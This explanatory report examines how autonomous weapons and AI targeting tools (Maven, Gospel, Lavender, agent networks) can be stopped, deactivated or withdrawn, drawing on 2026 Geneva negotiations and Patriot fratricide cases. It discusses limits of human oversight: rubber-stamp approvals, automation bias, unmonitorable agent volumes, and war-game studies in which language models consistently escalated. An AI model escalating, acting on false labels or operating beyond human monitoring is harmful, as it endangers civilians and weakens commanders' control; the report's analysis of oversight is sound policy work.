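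The American text is weaker on equipment than a clause requiring weapons that people "can" deactivate. The delegate said the law always requires a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. The delegate did not include neutralizing a weapon or intervening in its operation, because these are "at times not feasible". A state that buys drones without receivers could therefore avoid these two measures by truthfully reporting that intervention was not feasible.

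The table applies each wording to the drone with no receiver and a 40-minute self-destruct timer.

| Wording | Does the drone comply? |
|---|---|
| December 2025 draft | Yes |
| Chair's wording, August 2026 | Only if a weapon that neutralizes itself counts |
| United States, on neutralizing | Yes, if the timer matches the planned period of use |
| United States, on intervening | Yes, if a link was not feasible |
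| China | Yes, if the state saw no need for a link |

States also disagreed about whether the list of measures was compulsory. Australia could not accept wording that required the measures in all circumstances, and Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations. Israel wanted the list introduced with the words "can include, where appropriate". Pakistan preferred mandatory language, and Bangladesh warned that words such as "can limit" made safeguards optional. The chair's introduction to the list left the question open, and Norway's delegate called it clever because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional.

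That compromise helps a meeting reach consensus, but a procurement officer deciding whether to pay for a receiver needs to know if it is required. The chair's introduction would allow either answer.

The group also disagreed about limits that matter when nobody can send a weapon a command. The chair's August suggestions removed the limit on the number of engagements, on the view that "scale of operation" already included it. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked to restore it, while Denmark welcomed the deletion. The ICRC also wanted to restore a rule restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and military radars, a different version of which is still in the December draft. The rule would reduce the need for aborts, since a tank, unlike a requisitioned lorry, hardly ever becomes a civilian object while a drone is on its way. It would not help when the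 software mistakes a lorry for a tank.

### The point of no return

Ireland proposed a sentence requiring people to keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". This would have affected weapons in flight more directly than the deactivation clause. For the drones in the valley, it could mean that the operator must be able to act on the scout's report at any moment until impact.

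Finland's delegate replied that "all weapon systems have a point of no return", after which nobody can abort the attack, and that direct human control over autonomous weapons has the same limit. She asked the group to delete the last words of the sentence if it adopted the Irish text. Singapore gave the example of air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds and a person has no time to intervene meaningfully.

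Norway's delegate did not think the Irish sentence required constant control. He said that if the law requires somebody to make a judgement, that person must be able to apply the outcome to the weapon whenever the judgement is needed. He proposed adding a reference to reassessment when circumstances change, since the duty to take constant care of civilians continues after activation.

His reading answers Singapore reasonably well, because if nobody can make a fresh judgement during a five-second interception, the sentence requires nothing in that time. It answers Finland less well, because in the last seconds of a dive an operator may see clearly that the target is a lorry and be unable to act on it. Either the drone does not comply with the Irish sentence, or the sentence contains an unwritten exception for the point of no return. If states want that exception, they would do better to write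 it down and require designers to place the point of no return as late as they reasonably can.

Finland also argued that an autonomous weapon has an advantage because its onboard intelligence can abort the attack at any point in the authorized operation. This is true when the weapon can detect the reason to abort, such as a red cross on a roof two seconds before impact, and still has room to turn, but it doesn't help when a lorry has been mislabelled as a target.

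Pakistan distinguished between care, which is a standard of conduct, and capacity, which is an ability to act. Under a rule that requires only care, a commander who made a diligent assessment before activation has complied, whatever the weapon could do afterwards. This is the strongest reason for keeping a separate deactivation clause. The law of war already requires commanders to take care, so a clause that only repeats that requirement adds no protection.

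Sri Lanka went further and argued that timely deactivation needs real-time human control. That is partly right, since an operator who isn't watching can't tell when to act. But the scout in the valley was not controlling either drone, and his report was enough. An army needs a way to get such reports to somebody who can deactivate the weapon, which is less demanding than continuous control of every weapon.

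### What the group adopted on 4 September

The chair issued a revised draft on the morning of 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript of his introduction, he removed a paragraph on manufacturing and transfer, split the measure on the chain of command into two, and tidied the measure on changes to the mission. He did not mention a change to the deactivation clause. It probably stayed in the draft, since he announced the other deletion.

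The next day the group ran out of time before reaching agreement. It stopped the clock, a diplomatic practice that lets a meeting run past its deadline without changing the official date, and resumed in the evening. The formal adoption date is therefore 4 September, although delegates finished in the early hours of the 5th. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the final report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

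The deactivation clause probably survived that night in some form. At a later meeting, the chair told governments that the adopted text includes a requirement of control and human judgement and "relevant measures in this regard", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what Russia, the United States and other states had weakened. The cuts include all references to design and development, the mention of ethical considerations, and the terms predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Deactivation is not on the list, and Human Rights Watch would have had good reason to object to its removal, having asked states that same week to retain it.

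This evidence is indirect and doesn't show the wording. Austria complained that a few delegations had made last-minute changes to the text, some of them fundamental. The clause may have lost "timely" or gained "to the extent feasible", and either change would matter to a state that has to apply it. Anyone quoting the clause should use the final report, where it is most likely at the end of paragraph 36, judging from the numbering Türkiye used on the last day.

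Removing design and development weakens the clause even if its own wording stayed the same, because the decision to fit a receiver is made during design. A rule on use can still influence design, because a ministry has little reason to buy a weapon that its forces are not allowed to use. But that influence is indirect and comes late, when the ministry may already have paid for the weapons.

According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate said before the adoption that her government understood the text to create no new legal obligations. She also said that its references to control and human judgement should not be read as requiring constant direct human control. Others could dispute the first point only by citing existing duties, because the group's mandate left the nature of the instrument open.

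### Two more years

The report then went to the Convention's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. The expert group recommended that the conference endorse its elements and decide how the work should continue. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. By September, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 parties to the Convention, which is a majority of the parties but not a consensus.

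The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November with a compromise. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument and will then recommend what legal form it should take, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, saying that the path to a binding instrument "is still open". UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude such an instrument by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted that they had not agreed to start negotiating one immediately.

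States have two more years of drafting in which to repair the deactivation clause, and the American distinction between leftover weapons and attacks in progress would be a good place to start. The mandate may limit what they can add. Anews reports that the instrument is to address how the law of war is applied and implemented for autonomous weapons, alongside other possible measures. Delegations that regard a human off-switch as a new obligation could argue that it goes beyond applying existing law. Its supporters would then have to present it as a way of carrying out the existing duty to call off unlawful attacks, or place it among the "other possible measures".

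A treaty could also come from the UN General Assembly, which doesn't need consensus. In October 2026 its disarmament committee, the First Committee, approved a resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument. An Assembly treaty could contain a stricter stop clause than the Geneva talks will produce, but it would bind only the states that joined. The United States and Russia reportedly opposed an immediate mandate for binding rules in Geneva, and there is no sign that either would join a treaty negotiated without them.

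## What can be switched off in a decision-support tool that fires nothing?

The planning tool at headquarters uses the same image recognition as the two drones, and it has been proposing grain lorries as targets all morning. It fires nothing, and a person can reject any target it proposes. The drafts from the Geneva talks cover weapons that engage targets, so they leave out such tools. If the commander's "stop it" applies to the tool at all, the staff have to decide which part to stop and what to do with the lists it has already produced.

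### From sensor data to a list of targets

Armies collect far more images than their analysts can look at, so decision-support tools go through them first. The tools merge data from different sensors onto one map, mark objects that resemble something of military interest, propose some of these as targets ("nominate" them, in military terms), rank the proposals and suggest which unit could strike. A person then approves or rejects the proposals.

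The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, an American software platform that grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme founded in 2017. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains how it works. In 2024 the US command for the Middle East fed it data from 179 sources. Computer-vision models search live satellite and drone video and put a yellow box around each possible target. A user can select a box, compare the available weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the strike from the same screen and watch the result. Analysts can now also use large language models to question the data in ordinary sentences and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

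*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) studies the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed its version of Maven through a series of exercises. Using Maven, about 20 people in the corps's targeting cell matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. The exercises end with live fire at practice targets, so they provide little evidence of how 20 people would cope with farm traffic. Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 "high-quality" decisions an hour, counting both the targets chosen and the targets dismissed.

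Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven a program of record, meaning a formally approved programme with stable funding, in a memorandum of 9 March 2026 obtained by DefenseScoop (2026). Its role in combat is less clear. CSIS reports that the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times what was possible before. "Help" could mean that the software found the targets or only that it displayed targets people had chosen months earlier.

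### Official and press accounts of Gospel and Lavender

Accounts of the Israeli tools disagree. Journalists at +972 Magazine, relying mostly on unnamed intelligence officers, described Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) in late 2023 and Lavender in April 2024. Israel's armed forces (IDF, 2024) responded with a public explanation, which they updated in October 2026. Human Rights Watch (2024) drew on the press reports and on material by Israeli officers.

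| | Official Israeli account | Press reports and outside research |
|---|---|---|
| Gospel | suggests objects for an analyst to examine | generates lists of buildings to attack, including family homes |
| Lavender | a database that cross-references existing intelligence | gives residents of Gaza a score for suspected membership of an armed group |
| Who identifies the target | an analyst, after an independent examination | in practice the software, with a person as a "rubber stamp" |
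| Who approves it | an intelligence officer, and then a commander decides on the strike | officers had sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists early in the war |

Both sides agree that the tools exist, that the Israeli military uses them in its work on targets, and that people formally approve each strike. They disagree about how much those people contribute to the decisions. The military's public descriptions of the tools have also varied. *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), an NPR report published in December on the site of the Oregon broadcaster OPB, cited the military as saying that it used AI to select many targets in real time. On its page, the IDF now denies that the tools select targets.

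Human Rights Watch gives the fullest account of how Lavender may work. It relies on a 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, and believes that the tool he described is Lavender or a closely related tool. Engineers give the software data about people whom the military already suspects of membership, and about many unlabeled people. The software learns what distinguishes the suspects and scores everyone else by how closely they resemble them. Officers then reportedly set the score above which a person becomes a possible target. A 2021 book by the unit's commander lists features that could raise suspicion, such as sharing a chat group with a suspect or changing phones often. The official page does not mention scores or thresholds.

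### The model, a function, a feed or the use of the output

Different organisations supply the parts of a decision-support tool, so staff can switch off one part and leave the rest running. A planning tool, for example, might have a model that labels vehicles, a function that ranks them, a feed of drone video and an assistant that drafts briefings.

If the staff switch off the model, it produces no new labels, but the map, the messages and the positions of friendly units stay available. Maven's developers already swap models routinely. According to Probasco, a contractor brought in and removed companies that supplied algorithms, alongside a 90-day cycle of development and testing. Removing a supplier's model from every headquarters is a bigger job, closer to withdrawing a whole system. Even if one headquarters switches off a model, a second may still be mislabelling the same lorries, since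 Maven can also take in detections from outside systems. The assistant may also go on summarising labels the first model produced before it was switched off.

The staff could instead switch off one function. If the labels are mostly right but the ranking puts every vehicle near a road at the top, they can turn off the ranking and keep the labels. In a tool that scores people, officers can raise the threshold for becoming a target. Raising it from 70 to 90 out of 100 reduces the number of targets without changing the model's scores. Few people would call that "deactivating" anything, but it might prevent more wrongful strikes than replacing the model.

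Cutting a data feed can make a tool more dangerous. Human Rights Watch describes an Israeli system that used mobile-phone locations to show how many residents had left each of 620 blocks in Gaza. Israel had cut the power lines, so many people could not charge their phones. Suppose a block has 2,000 phones and 1,400 have dead batteries. A map that counts live phones would show the block as 70% empty, even if nobody had left. If engineers then disconnected the phone feed because it was unreliable, and the software treated missing data as zero, every block would look empty. A commander might read that as permission to use heavier weapons. So staff can safely cut a feed only if the tool shows "no data" in place of the missing information.

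An order to stop using the output leaves the software running. This is disengaging in the pilot's sense, and it takes one message and no engineer. It is also the only one of these measures that can cover targets already on the lists, depending on how the officer words it. The order could say "Do not act on any vehicle the tool has nominated", since "switch off vehicle recognition" would not cover lorries nominated yesterday. However, people must remember the order while the yellow boxes keep appearing in front of them.

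Shutting down the whole platform is the surest way to stop new errors, but it has the most serious drawbacks. Maven also shows where friendly forces are, and a headquarters that loses this picture in the middle of a battle may hit its own patrols. Twenty people who have been using the platform to do the work of hundreds would have to strike fewer targets or check each one less carefully.

### After 200 nominations

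Suppose the tool nominates 200 vehicles as launchers overnight. By morning the staff have approved 60 of them and crews have struck 15. A scout then reports that some of the 200 are grain lorries. Switching off the tool prevents new nominations, but the 185 vehicles not yet struck stay on the lists.

| Stage | Vehicles | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Nominated, not yet approved | 140 | staff mark them as suspect and check them again |
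| Approved, not yet struck | 45 | crews hold fire while analysts check them again |
| Struck | 15 | investigators find out what the crews hit |

The 45 approved vehicles are the most urgent. At five strikes an hour, the crews will finish the list in nine hours, but one analyst who needs 20 minutes to recheck each vehicle would take 15, so the order to hold has to come before the review. If one label in ten is wrong, though, about 40 of the vehicles are real launchers, and they can fire or drive away during the hold. Five analysts would finish the review in three hours, so the number of people a headquarters can spare for checking matters as much as how quickly it can switch the software off.

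The 140 unapproved vehicles are less urgent but easier to forget. An officer who comes on shift at noon and finds them in the queue has no reason to doubt them unless somebody has marked the queue itself. By then, copies may exist elsewhere. Maven sends targets digitally from analysts to decision-makers to firing units and has a feature for releasing intelligence to partner countries, so an allied headquarters may hold the same list. Other software may already have used the list. IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean research institute in Barcelona, describes an Israeli system called Fire Factory that analysed large amounts of data in 2021 to speed up the planning of air strikes. If a similar program has assigned aircraft to the 45 vehicles, switching off the recognition model does not change the flight schedule. A briefing may also include the claim that there is a launcher battery in the valley,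 without any list that a reviewer could trace.

The staff can find the tool's nominations only if each target's record shows where the target came from. An analyst might see the tool's yellow box, glance at the picture and enter the vehicle under her own name. Or a scout might report a vehicle that the tool then moves to the top of the ranking. A record that names only the approving officer would not show the tool's part in either case. The record should also identify the version of the model. If a fault arrived with an update at midnight, and the tool made 80 of its nominations before then, the reviewers can leave those until last. Maven supports the approval process digitally and can store assessments of strike damage, which should help. Probasco deliberately leaves out operational details, so her study does not show whether a reviewer could trace an old target back to the model that found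 it.

If the army files the 15 struck vehicles as confirmed launchers and engineers train the next model on those files, that model will also learn to mistake grain lorries for launchers. Similarly, if a tool scores people by their connections and the military wrongly lists a man as a member of an armed group, the scores of everybody in his chat groups may rise. Engineers can switch off that version of the software and still carry the error into the next one by reusing the data.

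None of the stop clauses mentions this follow-up work, although NATO's wording allows "steps" other than switching something off, which could include recalling a list. The legal duty to verify targets gives headquarters staff a stronger reason to do it. Once the commander knows that the software mislabels lorries, its nominations are weak evidence, and the 185 vehicles need to be checked again before anyone fires at them.

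### Noticing a wrong recommendation

An operator can see a drone turn towards a school bus and react. A decision-support tool draws the same yellow box around a vehicle whether the nomination is right or wrong, so the operator can't spot an error from the box alone. The trigger in the clauses is a system that "demonstrates" unintended behaviour, but a decision-support tool's unintended behaviour may be visible only to somebody who checks its answers against another source.

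The mistake may go unnoticed even after the strike, because a burnt-out lorry can look much like a burnt-out launcher from above, and an analyst may record a success. If the same recognition model helps to assess the damage, it will probably misidentify the wreck too.

Soldiers sometimes notice when an algorithm gets worse, as users in the 18th Airborne Corps did when the weather changed. They helped the developers improve it. This is encouraging, but the developers worked closely with the unit and took part in its exercises. The soldiers also said the algorithm still worked, so it is doubtful that they would have called its behaviour "unintended".

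Checking a sample of the nominations is the obvious safeguard, but a small sample gives less information than people expect. Suppose the army accepted the software on the understanding that 5% of its labels would be wrong, and the rate has now risen to 10%. An analyst who checks 30 of the 200 nominations has a 96% chance of finding at least one error. She would have had a 79% chance at the old rate, so finding one is almost no evidence that the rate has risen. If she raises the alarm only after finding three, she will miss the fault about four times in ten, and she would raise a false alarm nearly one time in five if the rate had not changed. To do much better she needs a larger sample, which takes analysts away from other work.

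Lavender may be a real case of an accepted error rate. Sources in the +972 report, excerpted by Longreads (2024), said officers used Lavender despite knowing that it made what they regarded as errors in about 10% of cases. If so, on the strict reading of "unintended behaviour", only an error rate above 10% would trigger a stop clause, not a single wrong name.

Advice about what to do next is harder still to check, because often no single answer is right. *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) summarises tests in which language models made the decisions in simulated crises. All five models in a Stanford war game showed patterns of escalation, and in a separate nuclear simulation, none of three newer models ever chose accommodation or withdrawal. The paper accepts that such results may not carry over to real operations. If they did, an officer who received one recommendation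 to strike harder would see a well-argued option, and only someone who compared hundreds of recommendations would see the bias.

The tool's role can be hard to establish even after a disaster. On the first day of the war in Iran, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab, beside a naval base. Küsters and Conradie consider it increasingly certain that Claude, the language model inside Maven, identified the school as a target. Their sources are a Substack post and a Guardian article, though the article's headline, that AI "got the blame", suggests a different explanation. The Pentagon announced an investigation. Until investigators publish the records, outsiders cannot tell whether the fault was in the software, an old database or a decision people made without either.

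### Is the person who approves already the stop?

Defenders of these tools can reasonably answer much of this by arguing that a missile needs an abort because it will strike unless somebody intervenes, whereas a nomination does nothing until somebody approves it. The approver can already stop the process by refusing. Both governments make this argument. The Pentagon says its AI does not select or strike targets and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The IDF says an analyst examines the evidence, an intelligence officer approves the target and a commander decides on the strike. Under its rules, a suggestion from Gospel can never be the only basis for a target.

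The argument holds when the approver has time to look at evidence of her own. If she pulls up a fresh picture and sees sacks of grain, the faulty label does no harm. The reported approval times suggest a much weaker check. A source +972 called B., quoted by Common Dreams, said he spent 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. At that speed, 36 targets take 12 minutes. He mostly checked that the voice on the phone was a man's, and said he had "zero added value as a human" apart from being a stamp of approval.

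Suppose a list has 1,000 names, 100 of them wrong, and such a check removes 30 of the wrong names because the voice on the phone is a woman's. Of the remaining 970 names, 70 are still wrong, about 7% instead of 10%. The check cannot detect the error when a man changed phones for an innocent reason or a suspect gave his phone to his son.

Fortune (2024) could not verify these accounts, which describe the early stage of the war. B. said that permission to bomb still depended on an examination of the expected harm to civilians, so the 20 seconds were not the whole process. The main question in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) is whether analysts vet the names again before they reach the team that carries out the strike. The official account of the rules and the press account of what happened in practice can both be accurate if soldiers did not follow the rules. The Conversation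 reports that an Israeli intelligence officer told Middle East Eye that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

The volume of strikes makes a long review of each target hard to imagine. Israel struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza between 7 October and mid-December 2023, or over 300 a day, according to OPB. An unknown share of these came from Gospel. In the American case, 20 people making 1,000 decisions an hour between them would each have 72 seconds per decision if they did nothing else, but that rate is only an aspiration from exercises. The 1,000 targets in the first day of the Iran war don't show how long approvals took, because many headquarters worked in parallel and may have vetted targets long before.

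Psychologists call people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily automation bias. Human Rights Watch says that studies, including some of military tools, have found that people scrutinise automated output less and may keep relying on it when other information contradicts it, but it gives no figures. Küsters and Conradie call the bias "acute" when language models assist with targeting, because the models present wrong answers fluently and confidently. The paper they cite for this is about implicit social bias, and their references on time pressure concern general choices about risk and loss. The tendency is plausible in a targeting cell, but these sources do not show how often an analyst there would approve a wrong target because the software proposed it.

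An army could measure how the tool's labels affect its own analysts by showing two groups the same 100 vehicles, with the labels visible to only one group. Ten of the vehicles would be lorries that the tool had labelled as launchers. If the group with labels approved seven of the ten and the other group approved three, the labels would be causing more than half of the first group's wrong approvals. Running the test once with 20 seconds per vehicle and once with five minutes would also show how much time the human check needs to be useful.

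Even a careful approver can stop only the attack she is asked to approve. If she refuses a lorry, the fault in the software remains, and an officer in the next valley using the same software may approve one a minute later. She also cannot refuse a target that a colleague approved yesterday. For approvers to work as a stop in the sense of the clauses, somebody has to count refusals across headquarters and notice when they rise, and there has to be a way to withdraw each approval. Officers who approve everything within seconds produce no refusals, so the count gives the least warning where targets are checked least carefully.

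### AI agents that start the work themselves

All of this assumes that a person starts each step, but the US military has begun to plan for AI to do so. In April 2026 the Joint Staff approved a revision of its targeting doctrine, which sets out how US forces choose what to strike. The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it. Bloomberg reviewed it, and NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, carried the story. According to the report, a new chapter on the future of targeting envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas a person initiates them now. It adds that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems".

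The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) records that the service updated its targeting manual on 1 May to incorporate changes from the joint publication, including 50 revised definitions, and added requirements on reducing civilian harm. The entry does not mention AI, so everything known publicly about the AI passages comes from one news organisation's reading. Those passages describe a possible future, and the same document warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. An appendix states that automation "is not a replacement for human thinking". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

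Two months later the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced a network of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user over several steps, such as running searches and acting on the results. According to its release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The release says the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". The Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank in the Middle East, describes a wider aim, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. The official release is the better guide to what the Pentagon says it has launched, though it does not rule out a later expansion.

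The difference between initiating and monitoring matters most when nobody is paying attention. If a person has to start each step, an unattended queue of nominations waits, but if an agent starts the steps and a person monitors, the steps continue until that person objects. Suppose an officer monitors ten agents that each act once every 30 seconds. She sees 1,200 actions an hour, or one every three seconds. She cannot assess them individually, so in practice she can only watch for a pattern and halt them all.

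An agent can also act without selecting or striking a target. It might send a drone to photograph a vehicle, open a target file, alert a battery or reserve a missile. Each action is harmless by itself but makes a strike on the vehicle a little more likely. If the agent acted on a false label, such as a lorry labelled as a launcher, staff have to undo each action after switching the agent off. Until they do, the missile stays reserved and the drone keeps photographing the lorry instead of the road where the real launcher is.

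The staff may not know which agents to switch off. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) quotes an unnamed Defense Department intelligence security official who has no direct role in the Agent Network. The official was enthusiastic about letting people "build their own agents", but said that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge and that governing them all will be nearly impossible. This is one official's view, but CSIS also describes a Maven feature, Agent Studio, that gives users interactive assistants, so the number of agents could grow quickly.

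Even a nearly complete inventory can miss agents that need to be switched off. Suppose 12 agents rely on the faulty vehicle recognition, and headquarters has a record of 90% of all its agents. If the gaps are random, the chance that its list includes all 12 is 0.9 to the power of 12, or about 28%. It would be safer for engineers to switch off the recognition model that all 12 use, or to cancel the access rights that let agents send messages to the batteries. Cancelling access also stops unrecorded agents, as long as they cannot send messages through a user's account.

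A usable stop order for an agent therefore requires engineers to end its access, cancel the tasks it has queued or passed to other agents, and obtain a log of what it has done since the fault began. The log matters most to the commander, who is still responsible under the new doctrine for the priorities, effects and timing of strikes in the area. If the agent worked through the night, only the log will show which batteries it alerted and which lorries it told them about.

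## What does it take to withdraw a whole system from operations?

The commander in the valley can order his own crews to hold their fire, but other units may be running the same recognition software, and their crews have not heard from the scout. To protect lorry drivers elsewhere, the armed force has to withdraw the system, which means taking a whole type of equipment, or one version of its software, out of operations. If the stop clauses concern systems and not individual shots, they are commitments to withdrawal.

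That reading fits clauses that address institutions rather than crews. It makes the promise easy to keep for rifles, which any army can lock in a depot. The promise is harder to keep for software that dozens of headquarters use every hour, when the people who once did the work by hand have moved to other posts. A force can withdraw such software quickly only if it has already given someone the authority to order the withdrawal, kept a list of the units that have the software, and provided those units with an alternative.

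### From a fault report to an order

The clearest published rule is in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), also known as JSP 936, which covers both weapons and decision-support tools. If an operational system is found "behaving in a way that is outside the acceptable bounds", it "must be taken out of use until reviewed at the appropriate level". The document uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for good practice.

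The British trigger is broader than "unintended behaviour" because it expressly includes ethically unacceptable behaviour. A system can do what its designers intended and still fall outside the bounds. But somebody has to set those bounds first, and a single mislabelled lorry could again fall within an accepted error rate. The sentence also illustrates a more general rule, which requires a halt when significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are occurring or catastrophic risks are present. An officer could therefore argue that a modest rise in errors does not qualify. The cover note describes the document as in many ways an "aiming point", and teams that can't meet a requirement may depart from it if they assess and manage the extra risk.

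The ministry also requires its staff to monitor the conditions in which a system operates, as well as its results. This could reveal the problem with the grain lorries before anyone reports a wrongful strike. If engineers tested the software only on spring imagery, it has not been shown to work in harvest traffic, and an officer can raise the alarm for that reason alone.

American guidance consists mostly of questions. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit includes Tradewind AI's *Responsibility flows questionnaire*, which asks "Who decides when to deactivate the system?", who decides to go back to an earlier version, and who decides to retire a system for good. A separate checklist, Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, asks how teams will detect failures and whether they have a process for "system rollback and/or stoppage" (rollback means reinstalling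 an earlier version).

The question format is older than the toolkit. In November 2021 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, published worksheets for suppliers and programme managers to complete at the planning, development and deployment stages, according to its *RAI Guidelines 2022 in Review*. The worksheets were meant specifically for the unit's own programmes, according to the 960th Cyberspace Wing's *Defense Innovation Unit Publishes 'Responsible AI Guidelines'*.

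Questions make a team think about withdrawal early, but the team can answer "the programme manager" without checking whether anyone can reach that person at two in the morning. In *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (2021), a study for the US Navy, Stumborg, Roh and Rosen collected 565 questions about the risks of autonomous systems, including whether people can deactivate systems that may behave in unintended ways. They suggested making such questions binding by rewriting them as "shall" statements in contracts.

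### Who may order a halt, and how fast

Suppose 40 units use the faulty software, each strikes two targets an hour, and one target in ten is a grain lorry. Together they hit eight lorries an hour. If the scout's report takes one hour to reach somebody with authority, that person takes three hours to decide, and the order takes two more to reach every unit, the units will hit 48 lorries in those six hours. The commander in the valley can hold fire at once, but this spares only about one of the 48.

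If a duty officer could order a temporary hold after half an hour, without waiting for the full decision, crews would hit 28 lorries instead of 48. But the hold would also prevent 72 strikes an hour on real launchers, which an army under rocket fire might not accept on the word of one scout. The duty officer therefore needs a rule about how much evidence justifies a hold. Two similar reports from different units might be a sensible threshold, since they suggest a software fault rather than a local mistake.

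The Ministry of Defence sets approval levels according to risk. AI uses with a critical ethical risk need approval from the department's second most senior civil servant or, in exceptional cases, ministers, while the service or command concerned approves those with minor or moderate risk. If the same levels apply to the review after a fault, returning a high-risk system to service would need very senior approval, but taking it out of service should not. Each major defence organisation has now appointed a senior officer for responsible AI, according to the UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*, and that officer could keep the list of people who may order a hold.

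The order also has to tell units what to do. In February 1991 an American Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 soldiers in a barracks. The battery's computer had been running for over 100 hours, and a timing error in its software grew the longer it ran. The US General Accounting Office found that Israeli users had reported the problem two weeks earlier. The programme office had then warned units about "very long run times", without saying how long was too long. Corrected software arrived the day after the attack. Restarting the computer would have cleared the error, but the crew never received an instruction it could use, such as "restart every eight hours".

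### Fallback, repair and return

The quickest fallback is usually the previous version of the software. It will not help if both versions were trained on the same mislabelled pictures, and it may bring back a fault that the newer version corrected. It may also be unable to read data in a newer format. Engineers therefore have to keep the old version working and test it regularly, which costs money even if they never use it.

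A gradual rollout makes rollback easier. For civilian agencies in Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Implement rollout and safe rollback mechanisms* recommends shifting work gradually between the old and new versions during an update. An army could install an update in four of its 40 units for the first week. If the update mislabelled lorries, about a tenth as many would be at risk as in a full rollout, and the other 36 units would still be running the old version.

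When no earlier version of the system will do, people have to take over its work. The Ministry of Defence wants training to include scenarios that force users back to older ways of working. However well trained, a targeting cell that has shrunk from hundreds of people to 20 can't quickly rebuild the old method, so it would have to strike fewer targets. The ministry also asks teams to consider whether a failing system should stop ("fail safe") or carry on with reduced functions ("fail operational"). A planning tool can usually stop, but a system that is tracking incoming missiles probably has to carry on in some form.

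Repairing software that learns from data may create new faults. Retraining the recogniser on pictures of grain lorries may make it worse at recognising launchers, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. The British rules therefore require engineers to test both existing and new behaviour after an update. If a system moves to different hardware, engineers must also analyse how the new environment differs from the one they tested it in.

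If repaired software labels 59 vehicles in a row correctly, a tester can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 5%, provided the vehicles resemble those in the field. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 correct labels in a row. No army can stage that many live trials for a missile battery, so it has to rely on simulations or on a separate safeguard. The UK's Military Aviation Authority (2025) acknowledges that AI may bring safety risks that are "difficult to quantify". It adds that nobody can yet prescribe how to resolve them without "architectural mitigation", which means designing the surrounding system to contain the fault.

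### The Patriot batteries in 2003

The best-known case of an armed force restricting a weapon after an error involves the Patriot missile system during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British board of inquiry, the Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The battery got no reply when it requested the aircraft's electronic identification, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

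The board also blamed factors besides the software. The criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were far too broad because they covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. Training had taught the crew to react quickly and trust the system. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew saw less of the surrounding airspace than they should have. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

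The next day an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft, but nobody was hurt. The army did not withdraw the Patriot. According to Scharre, who helped draft the 2012 directive, it kept the batteries' automatic mode for ballistic missiles but told crews to hold their launchers on standby, so that a person had to act before anything could fire.

On 2 April, near Karbala, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The system had reported an incoming ballistic missile. In Scharre's account, a commander ordered the launchers to "ready", intending to prepare for an engagement, but the system was still in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were available. The restriction meant that a person had to act before the system could fire, but the commander did not realise that readying the launchers was the last step. In 2005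 the Pentagon's Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot operation had been too automatic and recommended more involvement by operators.

The table compares the stops that the army might have used. It is partly guesswork, since nobody can rerun either engagement.

| Stop | Tornado, 23 March | F/A-18, 2 April | Protection that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort the missile in flight | unlikely, with seconds to recognise the aircraft | unlikely, for the same reason | all of it |
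| Switch off the anti-radiation missile category | probably saves the crew | no effect, since the system reported a ballistic missile | defence against ballistic missiles, but the radar is more exposed |
| Switch off automatic firing | no effect, since the crew chose to fire | gives the crew a chance to doubt the track | most of it, with slower reactions |
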